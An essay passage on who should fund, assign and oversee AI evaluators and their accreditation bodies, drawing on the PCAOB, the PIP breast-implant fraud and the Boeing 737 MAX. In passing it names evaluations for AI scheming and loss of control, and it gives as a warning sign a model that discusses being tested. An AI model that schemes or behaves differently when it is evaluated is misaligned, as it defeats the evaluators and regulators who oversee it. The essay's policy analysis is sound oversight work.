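A levy would fix the problem of companies leaving, because the law would require them to pay, but it wouldn't be enough if they could still choose who received the money. American banks used to have some choice of federal supervisor, and supervisors relied on fees from the banks they supervised. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal status and moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency. Congress abolished that office after the financial crisis. If several states or approved bodies supervised AI evaluators and each relied on fees, developers could similarly choose the most lenient.

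If a regulator assigns the evaluator, a company can't shop for a lenient one. The regulator could publish a list of qualified evaluators for each kind of harm and pick one at random, and the company could object only by naming a specific conflict of interest or security risk. The European Commission can already appoint experts to examine a general-purpose model, but in Illinois the developer will choose the evaluator. Regulators also have their own interests. A government trying to attract AI investment may prefer evaluators who cause little trouble, so the selection and any objections should be public.

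Philanthropy has so far let METR work without company money. Its donors include foundations and individuals, and it has received support from the British government's AISI and a small contract from the European AI Office. Having many donors makes it harder for any one of them to influence a finding. But donors fund the dangers they care about, and an evaluator of hiring software may never attract $71 million. Koivula and Tlaie also consider philanthropy too unpredictable to support the whole field. State funding could fill the gaps if legislators set the budget for several years at a time, so that a minister couldn't cut it after an embarrassing report.

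Legal protection would help evaluators however they are funded. Besides the protection from lawsuits that Brundage and colleagues suggest, a law could protect evaluators' employees who report pressure from a client. A company could still decline to renew a voluntary contract, however. To protect access as well, a legislature would have to give evaluators a right to finish any assessment they had started and require a company that ended one early to tell the regulator why.

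A regulator could start with tests for hacking and bias, because several organisations can run each one and a second team can repeat it. For these tests, it could use almost all of the Gujarat design, including random assignment of evaluators. For scheming and loss of control, it would have to keep using the few evaluators that exist, some of whom know the developers' staff socially. It should pay these evaluators from a levy, receive their reports unredacted, and hire a second team to read the underlying records.

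## Who checks the accreditation bodies

Hiring a second team to check an evaluator helps only if somebody has made sure that the second team is any good. Accreditation bodies do this for evaluators, but they too can be careless or too friendly with an industry. A sceptic could turn this into an argument against the whole arrangement:

1. An evaluator can be incompetent or biased without its clients noticing, so it needs a checker.
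2. The checker can be incompetent or biased for the same reasons.
3. The checker therefore needs its own checker, and so on without end.
4. Nobody can build an endless chain, so the organisation at the top goes unchecked, and the chain deserves no more trust than that organisation.

The false smoke readings in Gujarat are good evidence that evaluators need checking. Checkers may not fail for the same reasons, though, because checking is often easier than the original work. An assessor who couldn't break into a hardened network can still notice that an evaluator's computing bill is too small for the tests it reported.

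Two accreditation bodies can also inspect each other, and an injured customer can sue either one, so a checker doesn't have to be a higher authority.

A top layer of checking can be useful even if nobody checks it. Suppose evaluators get 20 of every 100 reports wrong, and each layer of checking catches half of the errors that reach it. One layer would leave 10 wrong reports, two would leave 5, and three would leave 2.5. But if the people in every layer trained together and none of them could recognise 10 of the errors, three layers would leave about 11 wrong reports, and no number of layers could leave fewer than 10. An extra layer is therefore worth paying for only if its staff are likely to notice errors that the other layers miss.

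In practice, a chain of checkers can end in four ways:

| Where the chain ends | Who does the checking | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Public authority | Voters, legislators and courts | They can't judge work they aren't allowed to see |
| Peer review | Other accreditation bodies | Peers may share a blind spot or go easy on each other |
| Liability | Injured people and their lawyers | Cases take years, and the certifier may be unable to pay |
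| Later harm | Anyone who compares certificates with accidents | Rare harms provide too few cases |

### How accreditation bodies check each other

International accreditation relies mainly on peer review. ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies, forbids them to sell the services they accredit or to coach applicants. To check that a body follows the standard, a team from other countries' accreditation bodies reads its files, interviews its staff and watches its assessors at work. Peers repeat the review at least every four years. A body that passes can join a mutual recognition arrangement, whose members treat each other's accreditations as equivalent to their own. A Canadian buyer can then rely on an Indian laboratory's report without inspecting the laboratory.

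Two associations used to run these arrangements, ILAC for laboratories and inspection bodies and IAF for certifiers. They merged into Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), which began full operations on January 1, 2026, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026). IAF closed the same day. Spain's accreditation body, ENAC, reports that the two associations decided in October 2019 to merge and that 156 accreditation bodies were among the first members admitted in 2025. ENAC dates the legal founding to October 2024, while Accreditation Canada's *A New Chapter for Global Accreditation* gives December 6, 2024 as the date of registration in New Zealand. Existing accreditations and marks remain valid during the 2026 transition year.

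Global ACI now manages recognition across all areas of conformity assessment, and it recognises regional groups such as APAC in the Asia Pacific. A single association should make it easier to handle AI evaluators whose work is partly testing and partly inspection. But the members still judge one another, and a body that writes a harsh review may later be reviewed by the body it criticised. Peers also check mainly whether an accreditation body follows proper procedures, so all 156 bodies could pass without anyone on their staff knowing whether an AI evaluator had given a model enough tokens.

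### The European Union's extra layer

EU law allows each member state only one national accreditation body. It must be non-profit, undergo peer evaluation, and not compete with the organisations it accredits or with other countries' accreditation bodies. This prevents laboratories from shopping among accreditation bodies, as they can in the United States, where several private ones compete for their business. But an applicant has nowhere else to go if its national body is slow or knows little about AI.

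For high-risk AI systems, the AI Act adds a notifying authority in each country. This authority decides which organisations may act as notified bodies and monitors them, but it can leave the technical assessment to the national accreditation body. The Commission and the other member states can object before a new notified body starts work. They have two weeks to do so if the applicant is accredited and two months if it relies on other evidence of competence. The Commission can also investigate a notified body, and suspend or withdraw its designation if the national authority fails to act.

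The chain therefore ends with a public authority that is subject to the EU's courts and parliament. None of this applies to the outside evaluators that developers hire for general-purpose models, because those evaluators don't need to be notified bodies.

### The American inspector of auditors

American accounting firms used to rely on peer review as well. Around the time Enron collapsed, Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, and gave it a passing report. After the scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of public companies.

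Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move* notes that the PCAOB is technically not part of the government. But the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, appoints its five board members and must approve its standards and budget, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC staff preparing in case PCAOB is eliminated* (2025). Most of the PCAOB's money comes from a compulsory fee, of which public companies owed $280.3 million and brokers and dealers $25.7 million for 2026, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC approves PCAOB's 2026 budget with major cuts to spending* (2026). An audit firm that dislikes its inspection therefore can't cut off the PCAOB's main source of income.

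The PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it audits at least 100 public companies, and at least once every three years if it audits fewer. Inspectors pick some of the firm's audits and check whether the auditors had enough evidence for their opinions. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits that fell short at the six largest firms:

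| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO USA | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Inspectors flagged faults in 66% of the brokerage firm audits they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). Inspectors choose most audits because they look risky, so such figures overstate how common bad audits are. No comparable figures exist for AI evaluators, because nobody regularly inspects their work.

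### How KPMG obtained the inspection list

Inspection results can improve even when audits don't. After KPMG did badly in PCAOB inspections, its senior staff obtained the PCAOB's confidential list of the audits it planned to inspect. They had colleagues revise the paperwork for those audits, even though KPMG had already issued its reports on them. According to the SEC's order, the scheme substantially improved KPMG's 2016 inspection results. The SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019) reports that KPMG admitted the facts and paid the penalty.

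In *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* (2018), the SEC alleged that the leaks came from PCAOB officials and announced charges against former PCAOB staff and former KPMG partners. The PCAOB (2022) later censured KPMG's former vice chair of audit and fined him $100,000 for supervisory failures. This was its largest fine ever for an individual in a settled case, but it may not deter a senior partner at such a firm.

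An AI accreditation body would hold similar secrets, such as which reports it will back-check and which models in a proficiency test have planted flaws. It should select the reports as late as possible and tell very few people.

### Better audits or a softer inspector

The Big Four's combined rate fell from 20% in 2024 to 8% in 2025. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), George Kramer, a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, puts the odds of this happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. He suspects the board or the SEC may have removed some of the inspectors' findings.

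An audit firm sees a draft of its inspection report and has 30 days to challenge it with the PCAOB. It can then ask the SEC to review the final version. Kramer points out that the PCAOB dated EY's report two months later than those of Deloitte and KPMG, which could mean that EY had challenged the findings. The PCAOB's chair, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at EY. Kramer admits that his explanation is partly speculation, since the law keeps the process secret. EY credits its inspection result to $1 billion of investment in technology and staff.

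BDO and Grant Thornton also improved, although their rates fell by a smaller proportion. Their improvement is weak evidence against special treatment for the Big Four. A better test would be whether companies with clean 2025 audits later have to correct their accounts as often as before. Kramer also suggests that Congress could demand the draft reports.

The SEC has meanwhile increased its influence over the PCAOB by replacing all but one of the board's members and cutting its budget. The House of Representatives also passed a provision to abolish the board, but the Senate removed the provision. The board's budget was $400 million in 2025. It has approved $350 million for 2027, subject to the SEC's agreement (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

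Some recent changes reduce outside scrutiny. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reported in August that the PCAOB planned to close its office for investors' interests. The PCAOB has also proposed to stop requiring the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. But it is expanding some of its other work, and its enforcement division has five new units, including one for "super intelligence" (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*).

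### A PCAOB for AI

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to set up a similar non-profit "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would write basic standards for auditors, inspect their work, and grant or revoke their credentials. It could inspect an audit by having a separate auditor repeat it with the same access. For serious violations, it could fine an auditor or refer the case for enforcement. A government would give final approval to its standards, but the non-profit could pay more than government salaries and so compete with AI companies for staff.

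The proposal includes several protections against capture, which happens when an overseer starts to serve the people it oversees or a particular political interest:

- Several governments could appoint and remove board members.
- Funding would come from diverse sources.
- The body would publish its rules on conflicts of interest.
- Many board members would come from outside both the AI industry and the auditing industry.

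The PCAOB's recent history supports involving several governments. A compulsory fee protected the board from the firms it inspects but not from the SEC, which controls the board's budget and membership. The 2026 budget also cut the chair's pay by 52%, to about $323,000, and the other members' by 42%. The chair's salary is still good, but the cuts show how easily a government can reduce the pay advantage that Brundage and colleagues are counting on.

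Involving several governments could also deadlock the board. If the United States wanted to revoke an evaluator's credentials and the EU didn't, the evaluator might keep working while they argued. The founding agreement would have to specify who can suspend an evaluator in an emergency.

Brundage and colleagues expect such a body to take time to set up. Until it exists, they want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public reports, at least every quarter, on the number of auditors and the quality of their work. These reports could begin without a new law, though the groups writing them would partly depend on money from the companies whose audits they judge.

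### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold nearly a million silicone breast implants between 2001 and 2010. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved its quality system in 1997 and certified the implant's design in 2004, on the basis that PIP used an approved medical gel called Nusil. From October 2002, PIP filled many of the implants with an unapproved silicone gel instead. TÜV inspected PIP's premises 13 times between 1997 and January 2010 and never found a breach, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP : la Cour de cassation ordonne un nouveau procès*.

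PIP usually knew when the auditors were coming, and its employees hid the unapproved gel beforehand. PIP also deleted its purchases of that gel from its computer records. But it did not falsify its records for Nusil, the approved gel, which showed no purchases in 2004. PIP made about 20,000 implants that year, as many as in the previous three years together. TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department, and comparing purchases with production would have shown that the numbers could not be right. A call to the supplier would have confirmed it. French health inspectors discovered the substitution in March 2010.

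TÜV, the certifier, failed most directly. The public authorities that had appointed it as a notified body were supposed to supervise it, but they didn't catch its failure. Injuries gave little warning. TÜV argued in court that PIP's implants had ruptured about as often as other makers' from 2002 to 2007, and that the rate rose only at the end of 2009.

TÜV says that it too was a victim of the fraud, as French criminal courts have confirmed. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) argues that the company's role was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test the finished implants. A management-system certificate for an AI company has the same limit. TÜV's argument is a reasonable answer to the complaint that it never analysed an implant, but a weaker one to the complaint about the gel purchases, since purchasing was one of the procedures TÜV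 checked.

### Who pays when a certifier is wrong

PIP went bankrupt, so many of the women sued TÜV. The courts took years to decide whether it was at fault:

- In 2015 an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found that TÜV had done nothing wrong. France's highest civil court overturned that decision in 2018.
- In 2017, in a German woman's case, the EU's highest court ruled that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. If there is evidence that a device may break the rules, however, it must take all necessary steps. The ruling, summarised in Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), leaves the conditions for liability to national law.
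- In February 2021 the Aix court held TÜV responsible. It admitted 13,456 claims and confirmed a provisional €3,000 for each, about €40 million in total, according to Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). It rejected 6,205 claims for lack of proof that the women had the certified model.
- In May 2023 the Cour de cassation (2023) upheld the finding of fault but sent the question of damages to a court in Lyon. The Aix judges had contradicted themselves by making TÜV responsible from April 2001, although the mismatch in the records was only there to find from November 2004.

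It took 13 years after the fraud was discovered to establish that TÜV was at fault. Liability this slow can compensate victims, but it won't stop a bad AI evaluator from approving the next model. Small evaluators also couldn't pay €40 million without insurance.

The EU court's rule could still help protect careful evaluators from ruinous lawsuits without excusing careless ones. Under this rule, an AI evaluator would be liable if it saw a clear warning, such as a transcript in which the model discusses being tested, and did nothing about it, but not for failing to search everywhere.

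*EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017) reports that the PIP case heavily influenced the revision of the EU's rules on medical devices. Notified bodies that certify higher-risk devices must now make a surprise visit to the manufacturer at least once every five years. Experts from the Commission and other member states also join the national authority in assessing notified bodies, so a lenient country can no longer approve one alone. These changes address both failures, although a visit every five years still leaves a company plenty of time to cheat.

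### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs in the United States, has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the work on its behalf, because they know the aircraft better and the agency can't hire enough engineers. A few dozen FAA staff supervised about 1,500 Boeing employees in this role. The US Transportation Department's inspector general later found that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for Boeing's 737 MAX.

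The Boeing 737 MAX had a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was too high. During development Boeing changed MCAS so that it could move the horizontal part of the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6, and it relied on a single sensor. Boeing didn't send the FAA certification documents describing the change. Some of the agency's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the people who decided on pilot training told the inspector general that they didn't. The FAA also agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings then activated MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died.

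This failure was higher up than TÜV's, because the FAA itself had lost track of what its delegates were approving. Boeing's delegates were well placed to notice the danger, but in a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. The FAA had another chance to act after the first crash, when it estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. It reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

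Under mutual recognition, regulators elsewhere had largely relied on the FAA's work on the Boeing 737 MAX, so the mistake spread to other countries. But it helped that those regulators were free to stop relying on the FAA. China grounded the MAX within a day of the second crash, and most other countries grounded it before the FAA did. European regulators then insisted on their own review before letting it fly again.

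In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve individual delegates, set penalties for companies that interfere with them, and made manufacturers disclose more about safety-critical systems. The reforms worked slowly, and in February 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing's delegates could still face retaliation. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some MAX aircraft, but only in alternate weeks. FAA inspectors issue them in the other weeks, which lets the agency compare their findings with Boeing's. An AI regulator that relied on a developer's own tests could make the same comparison by running every second evaluation itself.

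### Why AI is harder to oversee

An AI accreditation body would have to recruit from the same small group of experts as evaluators and developers. An expert on AI scheming might work for a developer, join an evaluator and later advise the accreditation body. Banning such moves would leave the accreditation body with people who don't understand the tests. It could instead keep new staff away from cases involving former employers and colleagues, and hire some people from fields such as aviation safety and forensic accounting. For example, noticing that the breast implant maker PIP's gel purchases didn't match its production required bookkeeping skills rather than chemistry.

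Secrecy makes it hard to check both evaluators and the bodies that accredit them. An accreditation body that inspected METR's November report on Anthropic would need to see the evidence that Anthropic redacted. If the accreditation body's findings were also confidential, as in the PCAOB's disputes with audit firms, the public would have to trust two organisations without seeing either one's reasons. The law could require the accreditation body to publish each inspection result and let a legislative committee read its complete files in private.

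Catastrophic harm is too rare to expose a bad certifier in time. Suppose that models approved by a good certifier have a 1% chance of a severe incident each year, and models approved by a bad one have a 5% chance. If the bad certifier approves ten models, there is a 60% chance that none of them has an incident that year. Observers would need to watch 59 of its models for a year to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one incident. There would also be a 45% chance of at least one incident among 59 models approved by the good certifier.

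For hiring software, an accreditation body could compare certificates with thousands of decisions within months. For catastrophic risks, it has to use substitutes, such as near misses, models with planted flaws and repeated evaluations. Near misses are useful only if somebody reports them, so the accreditation body should treat those who report them promptly more leniently than those who conceal them.

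### Which body should be at the top

A **government agency** has the strongest powers, since it can demand documents, enter premises and punish refusal. A court can overrule it. The draft federal bill by Representatives Obernolte and Lori Trahan would give this role to a federal centre, and California's Government Operations Agency already has part of it because it can suspend an auditor's designation. But agencies often struggle to match private salaries, and the FAA shows that legal powers achieve little without enough staff to use them. Ministers who want AI investment or dislike a particular company can also put pressure on an agency.

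A separate public body such as the PCAOB can have its own income and inspect firms in places where an agency can't. Critics of a merger between the PCAOB and the SEC warned that China would probably not let the SEC continue the PCAOB's inspections there, and that taxpayers would have to take over costs that companies and accounting firms now pay, according to the law firm Cooley's *The Coming SEC-PCAOB Merger*.

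In a **professional body**, the people who write the rules know how the tests work and can revise them quickly. Britain's new consortium on AI assurance could grow into one. A professional body would cost the public little, and the threat of expulsion could worry evaluators whose careers depend on their reputations. However, members would be judging their colleagues, as American accountants did before Enron, and a professional body usually cannot make an AI company hand over evidence.

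An international body would be hardest for any one government or company to control. It would also suit a market in which the same few evaluators work for clients on several continents. But it would depend on its members to enforce its decisions, and governments are unlikely to share classified tests with every member. It might also be slow to set up. ILAC and IAF opened their merged organisation just over six years after deciding to merge, even though they were already doing closely related work.

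National governments should therefore have the final say for now, through a separate public body funded by a compulsory fee and run by a board that no single minister can replace. Foreign accreditation bodies should repeat a random sample of the public body's inspections each year and publish what they find, leaving out only material that would help an attacker or a competitor. A professional body could train evaluators and investigate minor complaints, but it shouldn't decide whether its own members keep their accreditation.
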